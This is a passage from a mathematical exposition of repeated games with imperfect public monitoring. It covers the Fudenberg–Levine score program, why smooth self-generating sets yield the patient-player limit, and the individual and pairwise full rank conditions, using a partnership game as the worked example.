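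Wolitzky points out that partners who could send each other money openly could use this scheme literally, making the payments at the end of each period and shirking forever if anyone failed to pay. At a high enough δ below 1, they would get exactly (2, 2), which is impossible without money. Partners without money have to compensate each other with future effort. The score program assumes that payments are unlimited and have no side effects, and it doesn't show whether actual continuation play can imitate them.

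### A correction to the 1994 article

Fudenberg and Levine also stated the converse, that a score of λ·u(α) implies orthogonal enforcement. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) corrects this in a footnote, because the converse requires every signal to have positive probability under α.

The equation for λ·v shows the role of the extra condition. If the score equals λ·u(α), the expected loss is zero, so λ·x(y) must be zero after every signal that can occur when the players follow α. A signal that occurs only after a deviation has no weight in the sum, so the players can attach a severe punishment to it without lowering the score.

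For example, in a variant of version A, the signal is always good when both partners work, and good with probability 0.6 when one shirks. If x is (0, 0) after a good signal and (−2.5, −2.5) after a bad one, a partner who works gets 2, and one who shirks gets 3 − 0.4 · 2.5 = 2. So x enforces EE, the penalty never occurs when both work, and the score is 4.

Orthogonal enforcement cannot deter both partners from shirking. Each partner will shirk unless their payment is at least 2.5 higher after a good signal than after a bad one, so the sum of the two payments must be at least 5 higher after a good signal. But under orthogonal enforcement, the sum is zero after either signal.

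The mistake does little damage because it does not affect the inference used to prove that noise does not lower the payoffs patient players can attain. That proof involves finding transfers that destroy no value and concluding that the score is as high as it can be.

### Holding a player's payoff down

Let eᵢ be the direction that puts weight 1 on player i and 0 on everyone else. In the direction −eᵢ, the program minimizes player i's payoff, and (c′) becomes xᵢ(y) ≥ 0, so every signal must leave player i at least as well off as v does. The reasoning is the same as before. If v already gives player i the lowest possible payoff, no signal can lead to a lower one.

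Since the payments to player i cannot be negative, (a′) and (b′) imply

vᵢ ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) for every action aᵢ.

So vᵢ is at least the payoff from i's best reply to α₋ᵢ, which is at least the minmax payoff. The score −vᵢ is therefore at most minus the minmax payoff, whichever profile the players use.

It may be lower still, because the others may have to take costly actions to minmax player i, and the signal may be too uninformative to motivate them. This problem does not arise in the partnership game, where mutual shirking is a stage-game equilibrium that gives each partner the minmax payoff of 0. With x = 0, mutual shirking therefore achieves the best possible score in both directions.

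### Maximal half-spaces and the set Q

So far the action profile has been fixed. The maximal score in direction λ is the highest that any profile can achieve or approach:

k*(λ) = sup over α of k*(α, λ).

Here α ranges over all mixed profiles, and the supremum may not be a maximum. Suppose the signal is informative about one player's effort only when another player inspects. If inspections happen with probability ε, the fine that deters shirking is proportional to 1/ε. Because half-spaces are unbounded, the program allows fines of any size and can enforce effort for every positive ε, but at ε = 0 no fine deters shirking. As Fudenberg and Levine note, a profile's score can therefore be lower than the scores of profiles arbitrarily close to it.

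The maximal half-space in direction λ is

H*(λ) = {v : λ·v ≤ k*(λ)},

and Q is the intersection of H*(λ) over all directions. Doubling every weight doubles the score and leaves the half-space unchanged, so it is enough to consider vectors λ of length 1.

Q is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. It is nonempty because x = 0 enforces every Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Such an equilibrium's score in each direction is therefore at least its weighted payoff, so its payoff vector belongs to every maximal half-space and hence to Q.

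Q also lies inside V*, the set of feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minmax payoff. The score of a profile α in direction λ is at most λ·u(α), so every point of Q is feasible. The constraints in the directions −eᵢ exclude payoffs below player i's minmax.

Hörner and colleagues observe that dropping constraints from the program recovers both parts of V*. Without any incentive constraints, the scores describe exactly the feasible set. With only player i's incentive constraints, the score in direction −eᵢ is minus i's minmax payoff. Any gap between Q and V* is therefore due to the incentive constraints that these two simpler problems leave out.

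In principle, computing Q requires solving a program for each of infinitely many directions. Finitely many directions are enough for perfect public equilibria in pure strategies, because the limit set is then a convex polytope, as Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille show in *On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set*. This result fails for mixed strategies, even in two-player repeated games.

### Every equilibrium payoff lies in Q

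The central result about these scores is that E(δ) ⊂ Q for every discount factor δ. The proof applies the opening observation about the best equilibrium to each direction.

Fix a direction λ. The set E(δ) is nonempty, closed and bounded, as Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, shows, so it contains a payoff vector v at which λ·v is highest. Since E(δ) generates itself, some action profile α and continuation payoffs w(y) from E(δ) decompose v. They satisfy constraints (a) and (b) by the definition of decomposition. They also satisfy (c), because no point of E(δ), and hence no w(y), has a higher weighted payoff than v. So v and w are a candidate solution to the program for α, and

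λ·v ≤ k*(α, λ) ≤ k*(λ).

No point of E(δ) has a higher weighted payoff than v, so E(δ) lies in H*(λ). This holds for every direction λ, so E(δ) lies in the intersection Q.

The same bound holds with public randomization. A random draw at the start of a period only averages payoffs, and an average of points in a half-space stays in the half-space.

Fudenberg and colleagues also cover equilibria in which players may use only certain action profiles, such as symmetric ones. The set of equilibrium payoffs may then lack some of its boundary points, so λ·v may not reach a maximum on it. They therefore take λ to have length 1 and choose an equilibrium payoff v for which λ·v is within (1 − δ)ε of its supremum, for a small ε > 0. They then subtract ελ from every continuation payoff and δελ from v. Subtracting the same vector after every signal leaves incentives unchanged, and the shifted vectors satisfy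 (c). The score is thus at least λ·v − δε, and letting ε shrink to zero gives the same bound.

The proof does not require patience, so Q contains the equilibrium payoffs for every discount factor, but it can be far too large when players are impatient. In version A, a partner will work only if the continuation payoff after a good signal exceeds the one after a bad signal by some g with 0.3δg ≥ 1 − δ. Equilibrium payoffs lie between 0 and 8/3, so g is at most 8/3, and the condition requires δ ≥ 5/9. Below 5/9, permanent shirking is the only perfect public equilibrium outcome, so E(δ) is the single point (0, 0). But Q still contains (5/3, 5/3), because that is an equilibrium payoff when δ is at least 2/3. If Q has as many dimensions as there are players, the gap between E(δ) and Q closes as δ tends to 1.

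The inclusion at a fixed δ also depends on the players facing the same game every period. Hörner and colleagues extend the algorithm to stochastic games, in which payoffs depend on a state that changes over time. They note that at a fixed δ the equilibrium payoffs of these games need not lie inside the set the algorithm produces. The state may be poor today and better tomorrow, so continuation payoffs can exceed today's best payoff in direction λ.

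### The partners' highest total in version A

Consider the profile EE of version A in the direction λ = (1, 1). Write xᵢ(g) and xᵢ(b) for partner i's payment after a good and a bad signal. The program is to maximize v₁ + v₂ subject to

vᵢ = 2 + 0.9xᵢ(g) + 0.1xᵢ(b) for each partner,

vᵢ ≥ 3 + 0.6xᵢ(g) + 0.4xᵢ(b) for each partner,

x₁(g) + x₂(g) ≤ 0 and x₁(b) + x₂(b) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.3 · [xᵢ(g) − xᵢ(b)] ≥ 1. Each partner must be at least 10/3 worse off after a bad signal than after a good one. Now let X(g) and X(b) be the sums of the two partners' payments. Adding the two incentive constraints gives

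X(b) ≤ X(g) − 20/3,

and substituting this into the objective gives

v₁ + v₂ = 4 + 0.9X(g) + 0.1X(b) ≤ 4 + X(g) − 2/3 ≤ 10/3,

where the last step uses X(g) ≤ 0. The partners reach this bound by paying nothing after a good signal and fining each partner 10/3 after a bad one. The score of EE is therefore 10/3, against a first best of 4. The loss is

0.1 · (10/3 + 10/3) = 2/3,

the probability of a bad signal times the sum of the punishments that the two partners need.

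Transferring the fine from one partner to the other does not help. If partner 2 received the 10/3 that partner 1 loses after a bad signal, partner 2 would have a reason to shirk to make that signal more likely. Both partners have to lose after a bad signal, so the value they lose has to be destroyed.

The partners also cannot recover the loss with bonuses after good signals. A bonus of 1/3 each after a good signal and a fine of 3 each after a bad one would give the right incentives and average to zero. But constraint (c′) applies to each signal separately, and after a good signal the promised total would exceed the supposed maximum.

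To find k*(1, 1), one must also check the other profiles. Stage-game payoffs total 2 when only one partner works and 0 when both shirk, so none of these profiles can score more than 2. Mixed profiles need a separate argument, which Fudenberg and Levine give for games like this one. In version A, shirking gains a partner 1 and lowers the chance of a good signal by 0.3 whatever the other partner does. Payments that make a player willing to take an action against one behaviour of the partner therefore do so against any other. If some payments enforce a mixed profile, they also enforce each pure profile that the mixture can produce. The mixed profile's weighted payoff, including payments, is an average over those pure profiles, so at least one of them gives at least as much. Randomizing therefore cannot raise the score, and k*(1, 1) = 10/3.

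Since E(δ) lies in Q, no perfect public equilibrium of version A gives the partners a total above 10/3, no matter how patient they are or how differently they behave. The earlier limit of 5/3 each applied only to partners who always act alike. Converting the fine of 10/3 back into a continuation payoff at δ = 0.9 gives 5/3 − (1/9) · (10/3) ≈ 1.296, which equals the continuation payoff after a bad signal in the best symmetric equilibrium.

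The program has other solutions. Adding a fixed payment t from partner 2 to partner 1 after either signal leaves incentives unchanged and gives the payoffs (5/3 + t, 5/3 − t), which have the same total. The program places no limit on t. The scores in other directions determine how unequal the division of the 10/3 can be when the partners are patient.

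## Why smooth sets inside the bound generate themselves

The score program allows unlimited payments, whereas continuation payoffs in the repeated game must themselves be equilibrium payoffs. Q could therefore be much larger than E(δ), even for patient players. Fudenberg and Levine proved that the difference vanishes as δ tends to 1, provided that Q has as many dimensions as there are players. (If some players play only once, only the long-run players count.)

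The Fudenberg–Levine–Maskin proof uses smooth sets, which are compact convex sets with nonempty interior and a single outward normal at each boundary point. The outward normal at v is the direction λ in which no point of the set has a higher weighted payoff than v. A disc is smooth, but a square is not, because each corner has the highest weighted payoff in a range of directions and so has more than one outward normal.

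By the theorem, if W is a smooth set in the interior of Q, there is a δ̄ < 1 such that W is self-generating at every δ above δ̄.

Bounded self-generating sets contain only equilibrium payoffs, so W ⊂ E(δ) for these discount factors. Shrinking Q slightly towards one of its interior points gives a set K. By the first step of the proof, some smooth set contains K and lies in the interior of Q, so K ⊂ E(δ) ⊂ Q for δ close enough to 1. Since K can be arbitrarily close to Q, E(δ) converges to Q as δ → 1.

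As Fudenberg and colleagues note, the limit of E(δ) is the same with and without public randomization, so any payoffs missing from E(δ) without it must lie closer to the boundary of Q as δ approaches 1. The condition on dimensions ensures that Q has an interior, so W can be placed inside it. Cases where Q has no interior, such as a line segment in the plane, need a modified program.

### How much room a curved boundary leaves

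Suppose the players want to support a boundary point v of W. In the notation of the score program, the continuation payoff after signal y is

w(y) = v + [(1 − δ)/δ] · x(y),

where the payments x(y) do not depend on δ. The continuation payoffs therefore need to vary only by an amount of order 1 − δ. For patient players, they all lie close to v.

Close to v, a smooth set looks almost like the half-space used in the score program. A disc shows how good the approximation is. Let the disc have radius R and let λ be the normal at v, scaled to length 1, so that the centre is v − Rλ. The point v + z belongs to the disc if its distance from the centre is at most R, that is, if |Rλ + z|² ≤ R². Expanding the square gives the condition

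|z|² ≤ −2Rλ·z.

The left side is the squared length of the move z, and −λ·z on the right is how far it goes inward. A move along the tangent has λ·z = 0 and leaves the disc, however short. But if z goes inward at all, shrinking it eventually brings v + z into the disc, because halving z divides the left side by four and the right side only by two.

Wolitzky uses Pythagoras' theorem to compare the room for sideways movement with the amount that incentives need. At a depth d below the tangent, a disc of radius R extends √(2Rd − d²) to either side. The proof places the continuation payoffs at a depth of order 1 − δ, where there is room of order √(1 − δ) for sideways movement. Incentives need sideways movements of order 1 − δ, which is much smaller when δ is near 1. If 1 − δ is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

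Fudenberg and Levine explain the same fact differently. Within a distance of order 1 − δ from v, the boundary is only about (1 − δ)² from its tangent, so an inward shift of order 1 − δ more than offsets the curvature. Wolitzky also credits Matsushima, who published related work in 1989, with the insight that this makes smooth sets self-generating.

### The proof

Any compact set K in the interior of Q can be enclosed in a smooth set W that also lies in the interior of Q. Fudenberg and colleagues take W to be all points within a distance R of the convex hull of K, with R small enough to keep W in the interior of Q. If K is a polygon, this adds a border of width R and rounds off the corners. W is smooth because it has only one outward unit normal at each boundary point v. The nearest point c of the hull is at distance R from v, so the ball of radius R around c lies inside W and touches its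 boundary at v. Any half-space that contains W and has v on its boundary also contains this ball, and the ball has only one tangent plane at v. The only outward unit normal to W at v is therefore (v − c)/R.

**A profile with a higher score.** Let λ be the normal at v. Since v is in the interior of Q, points slightly further out in direction λ also belong to Q, so k*(λ) exceeds λ·v. By the definition of k*(λ), some action profile α has a score above λ·v. That is, some payments x(y) with λ·x(y) ≤ 0 enforce α and give the players a payoff vector v* with λ·v* > λ·v. Let g = λ·v* − λ·v.

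The vector v* may be far from v, and may not even be feasible. The players borrow only the profile and its incentives.

**Shifting the payments.** Add the same vector v − v* to the payment after every signal:

x′(y) = x(y) + v − v*.

A constant payment does not affect anyone's incentives, so x′ still enforces α. It changes the players' payoff from v* to v, as required, and lowers the weighted value of every payment by g, so λ·x′(y) ≤ −g. Every continuation payoff therefore lies strictly below the tangent at v.

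**Raising the discount factor.** The continuation payoffs are w(y) = v + [(1 − δ)/δ] · x′(y). As δ rises, each one moves towards v along a straight line that starts inside the tangent. Let X be the length of the longest vector x′(y). By the condition for a ball, all the continuation payoffs lie in W if

[(1 − δ)/δ] · X² ≤ 2Rg, or equivalently δ ≥ X² / (X² + 2Rg).

The players need more patience if the incentives require larger payments, the boundary curves more sharply, or the borrowed profile has only a slightly higher score. If the inequality is strict, the continuation payoffs are in the interior of W.

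X is finite because there are finitely many signals. Fudenberg and colleagues say their proof extends easily to infinitely many actions, but that infinitely many signals would raise measure-theoretic complications.

**Interior points.** If v is in the interior of W, the direction of the continuation payoffs is irrelevant, because all sufficiently short moves stay inside. Fudenberg and Levine let the players use a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which needs no incentives. The continuation payoff is then the same after every signal:

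w = v + [(1 − δ)/δ] · (v − u(α)),

and it approaches v as δ tends to 1. Fudenberg and colleagues could not rely on this, because they also study equilibria that allow only certain action profiles, and these may exclude every Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They instead take any enforceable profile, shift its payments to give v, and scale them down in the same way.

**One discount factor for the whole set.** So far, each point v has its own threshold discount factor, and these thresholds could be arbitrarily close to 1. To rule this out, let δᵥ be a discount factor at which all of v's continuation payoffs are in the interior of W. Moving them all by the same small vector h keeps them in W and leaves incentives unchanged, while v moves by δᵥh. The same profile therefore supports every payoff vector in a neighbourhood of v at δᵥ.

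Fudenberg and Levine call a set locally generated if it has this property at every point, and credit the method to their work with Maskin. Since W is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Let δ̄ be the highest of the corresponding discount factors. Since W is convex, a point of W that is decomposable on W at one discount factor is also decomposable at every higher one. All of W is therefore decomposable on W at every δ above δ̄.

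The proof shows that some δ̄ exists, but not its value or how it depends on the set and the signal. Calculating the value requires specifying the game.

### Boundaries that curve too sharply

For every boundary point of the sets built in the first step, there is a ball inside the set that touches the boundary at that point. This isn't true of all smooth sets. A boundary that looks like the curve |t|^(3/2) near its lowest point has a single normal there, but its curvature is infinite, so no disc inside the set touches that point. Earlier proofs excluded such cases by assuming that the boundary was twice continuously differentiable. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a single normal at each point is enough.

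Suppose that v is a boundary point of a smooth set W, λ is its normal, and κ and κ′ are positive numbers. They prove that for some small ε, every point at least κε below the tangent at v and at most κ′ε away from v is in the interior of W. If this were false, there would be a sequence of points vₘ, one for each ε = 1/m, that satisfied both conditions without being in the interior. A half-space with some normal λₘ of length 1 would separate each vₘ from W, so that λₘ·v ≤ λₘ·vₘ. Since λ·(vₘ − v) ≤ −κ/m,

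(λₘ − λ)·(vₘ − v) ≥ κ/m.

But vₘ is at most κ′/m away from v, so the length of λₘ − λ is at least κ/κ′ for every m. Some subsequence of the λₘ would converge to a second normal at v, which contradicts smoothness.

For the curve |t|^(3/2), the room at depth d is of order d^(2/3). This is less than for a disc, where the room is of order √d, but it still exceeds any fixed multiple of d once d is small enough.

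### What goes wrong at a corner

Version B of the partnership game, which has a separate signal for each partner, shows why smoothness matters. Let W be the square of payoff vectors that give each partner between 1 and 1.8. The corner (1.8, 1.8) is not decomposable on W at any discount factor.

No continuation payoff in the square gives either partner more than 1.8, so the partners can be fined but not paid. To deter a partner from shirking, the expected fine must be at least 10/3 higher after a bad signal about that partner than after a good one, and a bad signal has probability 0.1 even when the partner works. A partner who works therefore gets at most 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. If one partner never works, the other gets at most 0. In either case, the partners cannot both get 1.8.

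Greater patience does not help at the corner (1.8, 1.8), because the square looks the same there at every scale. A continuation payoff outside the quadrant below and to the left of the corner stays outside as it moves toward the corner along a straight line. At a smooth boundary point, the same movement eventually brings the payoff inside the set.

Patient partners can sustain the payoff (1.8, 1.8) even though the square is not self-generating. The disc with centre (1.4, 1.4) and radius 0.57 contains this payoff, lies in the interior of Q and is self-generating for δ close enough to 1. Rounding the square's corners would also make it self-generating for patient partners, although corners with a smaller radius would require a higher δ.

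### A disc for version B

The disc with centre (1.2, 1.2) and radius 0.5 has the boundary point v ≈ (1.554, 1.554) in the direction (1, 1). The partners can support v by playing EE with the transfers from the score program, scaled by (1 − δ)/δ. Before scaling, a partner whose signal is bad gives the other 10/3, and the transfers cancel if both signals are bad. Shirking makes a bad signal more likely, which raises the shirker's expected transfer by exactly enough to offset the gain.

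These transfers would give each partner the full 2, which is 0.446 more than v. The shift therefore subtracts 0.446 from both partners' payments after every signal:

| Signals | Probability under EE | Partner 1's payment | Partner 2's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.81 | −0.446 | −0.446 |
| Only 1's good | 0.09 | 2.887 | −3.780 |
| Only 2's good | 0.09 | −3.780 | 2.887 |
| Both bad | 0.01 | −0.446 | −0.446 |

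The longest payment vectors occur when exactly one signal is bad. Their squared length is 2.887² + 3.780² ≈ 22.62, and all four vectors point inward by 0.446 · √2 ≈ 0.631. Since 2R = 1, the continuation payoffs lie in the disc if

[(1 − δ)/δ] · 22.62 ≤ 0.631,

which holds when δ is at least about 0.973. The distances behind this threshold are as follows:

| δ | Depth below the tangent | Sideways movement needed | Room at that depth |
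|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0332 | 0.248 | 0.179 |
| 0.973 | 0.0175 | 0.1308 | 0.1312 |
| 0.99 | 0.0064 | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

From δ = 0.99 to 0.999, the movement needed falls to about a tenth and the room only to about a third.

The rest of the boundary needs other transfers and sometimes other actions. Where the normal is (λ₁, λ₂) with both weights positive, a fine of 10/3 on partner 1 must give partner 2 a gain of (10/3) · λ₁/λ₂ to keep the weighted total constant. A fine on partner 2 must give partner 1 a gain of (10/3) · λ₂/λ₁. One of these gains grows without limit as the normal approaches an axis, so no single discount factor would work if the partners used EE at every such point. They therefore change the actions with the direction:

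| Outward normal | Actions today | Who needs an incentive to work |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights positive, at least 26° from each axis | EE | Both partners |
| From 26° above (1, 0) to 65° below it | SE | Partner 2 |
| From 26° right of (0, 1) to 65° left of it | ES | Partner 1 |
| All other directions | SS | Nobody |

In the direction (1, 0), for example, the partners play SE, which gives payoffs of (3, −1). Partner 1 wants to shirk anyway. Partner 2's payoff has no weight in this direction, so a fine on partner 2 doesn't lower the weighted sum of payoffs and needs no offsetting gain.

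With these choices, every boundary point is decomposable on the disc at δ = 0.99. The points where the partners switch between EE and one of the unequal profiles need the highest δ, about 0.988. A point inside the disc can be decomposed with the same actions and fines as the boundary point in the same direction from the centre, with a constant added to the payments to match its own payoffs. The whole disc therefore generates itself at δ = 0.99 without public randomization, and every point in it is an equilibrium payoff.

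### Two periods of play

As with any self-generating set, the partners need to track only the current pair of continuation payoffs. Here, the direction of that pair from the centre of the disc determines today's actions, and the new signals determine the next pair.

Suppose δ = 0.99 and the partners start at (1.554, 1.554) and play EE. If both signals are good, or both are bad, the next pair is (1.549, 1.549). If only partner 1's signal is bad, the next pair is (1.515, 1.583), so the bad signal moves about 0.034 from partner 1 to partner 2 compared with two good signals.

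The new pair lies about 50.5° above the horizontal from the centre, so the partners play EE again in the second period. But the slope of the boundary has changed, and so have the terms of the transfers. Before scaling, partner 1 still loses 10/3 after a bad signal, but partner 2 now gains only 2.75. If partner 2's signal is bad, partner 2 loses 10/3 and partner 1 gains 4.05. The possible pairs after the second period are:

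| Signals in period 2 | Partner 1's continuation payoff | Partner 2's continuation payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 1.510 | 1.579 |
| Only 1's good | 1.551 | 1.545 |
| Only 2's good | 1.476 | 1.607 |
| Both bad | 1.517 | 1.573 |

A bad signal about partner 2 roughly cancels the earlier one about partner 1. A second bad signal about partner 1 increases the imbalance. In either case, both partners keep working for now.

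Partner 1 has to work alone only if the imbalance keeps growing. After four consecutive periods in which only partner 1's signal is bad, the payoff pair is about (1.39, 1.64), at an angle of 66°. The partners then play ES, in which partner 1 works and partner 2 shirks. Partner 1 accepts a payoff of −1 in that period because shirking would make another bad signal more likely and lower partner 1's future payoffs further.

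Even if all signals are good, the partners don't work forever. They receive 2 in each period although their target is only 1.554, so the continuation payoff has to fall gradually. After 59 such periods it drops just below 1.2, and both partners shirk for a period. From then on, if the signals stay good, the continuation payoff stays near the centre of the disc, and the partners work in about three periods out of five and shirk in the rest.

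The theorem does not provide one strategy that works for all patient players. At a different δ, the same payoff vector generally has different continuation payoffs, and the partners may follow a different sequence of actions. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that are robust to changes in the discount factor. This requirement becomes relatively more restrictive as monitoring gets worse, loosely because it makes mixed actions hard to enforce. A player who randomizes must be exactly indifferent between the actions played, and continuation payoffs that create this indifference at one discount factor usually don't at another.

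## Telling players' deviations apart: the rank conditions

Patient players can attain almost everything in Q, so noise limits their payoffs only where the scores fall short of the best weighted payoffs in the stage game. A profile has its full score if the players can enforce it orthogonally, with continuation payoffs that transfer value between them without destroying any. Whether such continuation payoffs exist depends largely on what the players can infer from the signal.

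Players might want to infer three things from the public signals: whether anyone deviated, which action a particular player took, and which of two players deviated. In version A of the partnership game, if one partner always shirked while the other worked, a long record of signals would reveal that one of them was shirking, but never which one.

Players may also know who is responsible without knowing what that player did. Suppose a worker can make full, half or no effort, and the chance of a good result is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.6 respectively. A success rate of 0.75 is equally consistent with steady half effort and with tossing a coin each period to choose between full effort and none.

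### One player's actions

For a profile α, let Pᵢ(α₋ᵢ) be the matrix with one row for each of player i's actions and one column for each signal y. The row for action aᵢ lists p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ), the probability of each signal when player i takes aᵢ and everyone else follows α. In version A, when partner 2 works, partner 1's matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.1) for working and (0.6, 0.4) for shirking.

The profile has individual full rank for player i if these rows are linearly independent, so that the matrix has rank |Aᵢ|, the number of i's actions. Levin compares this to identification in statistics, where the player's action is the unknown parameter and the signal is the data. Individual full rank requires at least as many signals as the player has actions, which Levin considers a strong requirement. Version A has just enough signals, since there are two and each partner has two actions, but the example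 of the worker with three effort levels and two possible results has too few.

If a profile has individual full rank for every player, it is enforceable. To prove this, look for payments xᵢ(y) that give player i the same total cᵢ from every action:

Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) xᵢ(y) = cᵢ − uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ), for every action aᵢ.

This is a system of linear equations with one equation per action, one unknown per signal and coefficient matrix Pᵢ(α₋ᵢ). Because the rows are independent, it has a solution for any right-hand side. Player i is then indifferent among all actions, so the prescribed action is optimal, even if it is mixed. Solving the system for each player separately enforces the whole profile. For EE in version A with cᵢ = 2, the solution is the familiar bonus of 1/3 after a good signal and fine of 3 after a bad one.

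Enforcement alone requires less than full rank. A pure profile is enforceable exactly when no player has a deviation, pure or mixed, that leaves the signal distribution unchanged and raises their stage-game payoff. Manea points out that no continuation payoffs can deter such a deviation. Conversely, suppose no continuation payoffs satisfy player i's incentive constraints. Then, by linear programming duality, some weighted sum of the constraints, with nonnegative weights, is a contradiction. Scaled to sum to 1, those weights are the probabilities of a mixed action that gives player i a higher stage-game payoff than the prescribed action and produces the same signal distribution.

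For the worker with three effort levels, suppose that no effort saves 1 unit of disutility compared with full effort, and half effort saves m. A large enough bonus for a good result enforces full effort. Half effort is enforceable only if m is at least 1/2, because tossing a coin between full effort and no effort produces the same distribution of results and saves 1/2 on average.

### Two players' actions

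To compare deviations by two players, stack their matrices on top of each other and call the result Pᵢⱼ(α). In version B, which has a separate signal for each partner, the stacked matrix at EE is as follows:

| | Both good | Only 1's good | Only 2's good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 works** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| **Partner 2 works** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
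| **Partner 2 shirks** | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Two rows are identical because both give the signal distribution when nobody deviates. Every stacked matrix has a similar linear dependency, because averaging player i's rows with the probabilities in αᵢ gives the same result as averaging player j's rows with the probabilities in αⱼ, namely the signal distribution under α. The rank is therefore at most |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1. The profile has pairwise full rank for players i and j if the rank equals this maximum.

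In version B the stacked matrix can have rank at most 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and it has this rank at EE. Shirking by partner 1 changes the four signal probabilities by (−0.27, −0.03, 0.27, 0.03), shirking by partner 2 changes them by (−0.27, 0.27, −0.03, 0.03), and neither change is a multiple of the other. Version A has only two signals, so its stacked matrix has two columns and cannot have rank 3 at any profile.

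Pairwise full rank implies individual full rank for both players. The rows of the two matrices always have one distribution in common, so the rank of the stacked matrix is at most the sum of the separate ranks minus 1. If either matrix lacked full rank, the stacked matrix would therefore fall short of the rank that pairwise full rank requires.

In their abstract, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin state the central condition in terms of deviations. There must be profiles at which no deviation by one of two players produces the same signal distribution as a deviation by the other. Pairwise full rank guarantees this. If mixed actions αᵢ′ and αⱼ′ produced the same distribution, they would give a linear dependency among the rows. Pairwise full rank allows only the built-in dependency between αᵢ and αⱼ, and since probabilities sum to 1, αᵢ′ would have to equal αᵢ and αⱼ′ would have to equal αⱼ.

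At a pure profile, the rank condition requires slightly more than being able to tell deviations apart, because it also rules out deviations with exactly opposite effects. Suppose that shirking by partner 1 makes a bad signal more likely and shirking by partner 2 makes it less likely, perhaps because partner 2's job is to look for faults. In the direction (1, 1), a transfer from partner 1 to partner 2 after a bad signal, and in the other direction after a good one, motivates both to work. But in the direction (1, −1), orthogonal payments must reward both partners or fine both, and any reward that encourages one to work encourages the other to shirk. Version A has the reverse problem, since common rewards work there and transfers do not. Pairwise full rank ensures that suitable payments exist in both directions.

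### Transfers between two players

Take a direction λ that puts nonzero weight on players i and j and none on anyone else. Orthogonal payments must satisfy λᵢxᵢ(y) + λⱼxⱼ(y) = 0 after every signal, so player i's payment determines player j's:

xⱼ(y) = −(λᵢ/λⱼ) · xᵢ(y).

Substituting this into j's indifference conditions turns both players' conditions into equations for the same unknowns:

Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) xᵢ(y) = cᵢ − uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ), for every action aᵢ of player i;

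Σ p(y|aⱼ, α₋ⱼ) xᵢ(y) = −(λⱼ/λᵢ) · [cⱼ − uⱼ(aⱼ, α₋ⱼ)], for every action aⱼ of player j.

The coefficients now form the stacked matrix. Under pairwise full rank, its rows have only the built-in dependency, so a solution exists if the right-hand sides respect that dependency too. Averaging i's equations with the weights αᵢ must give the same number as averaging j's with the weights αⱼ, which means that

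cᵢ − uᵢ(α) = −(λⱼ/λᵢ) · [cⱼ − uⱼ(α)].

Setting cᵢ = uᵢ(α) and cⱼ = uⱼ(α) makes both sides zero. The expected payments are then zero, both players are willing to follow α, and they receive their stage-game payoffs. The other players' payments have no weight in this direction, so individual full rank is enough to enforce their actions. The score of α is therefore λ·u(α), the highest possible.

In version A, no transfers work at EE in the direction (1, 1) because two of the equations contradict each other. Both contain the row (0.6, 0.4), but the expected transfer to partner 1 would have to be 1 lower in one equation and 1 higher in the other.

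### From two players to many

Wolitzky calls a direction regular if it puts nonzero weight on at least two players. A profile can be enforced orthogonally in every regular direction if it can be enforced orthogonally in every direction that puts nonzero weight on exactly two players.

Suppose λ puts weight on three or more players, arranged in a circle. For each pair of neighbours, take payments that enforce both players' actions and keep the pair's λ-weighted sum at zero. Each player then has two sets of payments, one from each pair the player belongs to, and either set enforces the player's action. The average of the two also enforces it, because incentive constraints are linear in the payments. When every player receives this average, the weighted sum over all players is half the total of the pairs' sums, so it is also zero.

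Suppose there are three partners with equal weights and a separate signal for each. If a partner needs an expected-value-neutral fine of 10/3 for a bad signal, as in version B, that partner pays 5/3 to each of the other two.

So a profile with pairwise full rank for every pair of players is orthogonally enforceable in every regular direction. Directions that weight only one player need a different argument, because orthogonal payments to that player must be zero and so can't provide any incentive.

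### A signal that depends only on how many work

Version C of the partnership game has the same payoffs and three signals. It divides version A's good signal into "excellent" and "good":

| Partners working | Excellent | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With three signals, the stacked matrix can have rank 3, but at EE its rank is only 2. The signal distribution is the same whichever partner shirks, so the matrix has only two different rows. The extra signal also doesn't improve the score of EE in the direction (1, 1), which is still 10/3, as in version A, because the partners still have to be fined together after a bad signal.

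Now let partner 1 work for sure and partner 2 work with probability 0.99. The stacked matrix becomes:

| | Excellent | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 works** | 0.497 | 0.4 | 0.103 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 0.199 | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| **Partner 2 works** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Its rank is 3. The probability of "good" is 0.4 if one or both partners work and lower if neither does. If partner 1 shirks, there is a 1% chance that partner 2 is shirking too, so the probability falls to 0.398. If partner 2 shirks, partner 1 is certainly working, so the probability stays at 0.4.

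The partners can base transfers on this tiny difference. In the direction (1, 1), partner 2 could pay 1,000 to partner 1 after "good", 10/3 after "bad" and nothing after "excellent". Partner 1 would pay back 400.34 every time, which makes the expected net transfer zero.

If partner 2 shirks, the chance of a bad signal rises by 0.3 and the amount partner 2 expects to pay rises by 1, which cancels the gain from shirking. If partner 1 shirks, partner 1 also gains 1 directly and another 1 from the higher chance of a bad signal, but the chance of receiving the 1,000 falls by 0.002, which lowers partner 1's expected payoff by 2. Both partners are therefore indifferent between working and shirking, and no value is lost.

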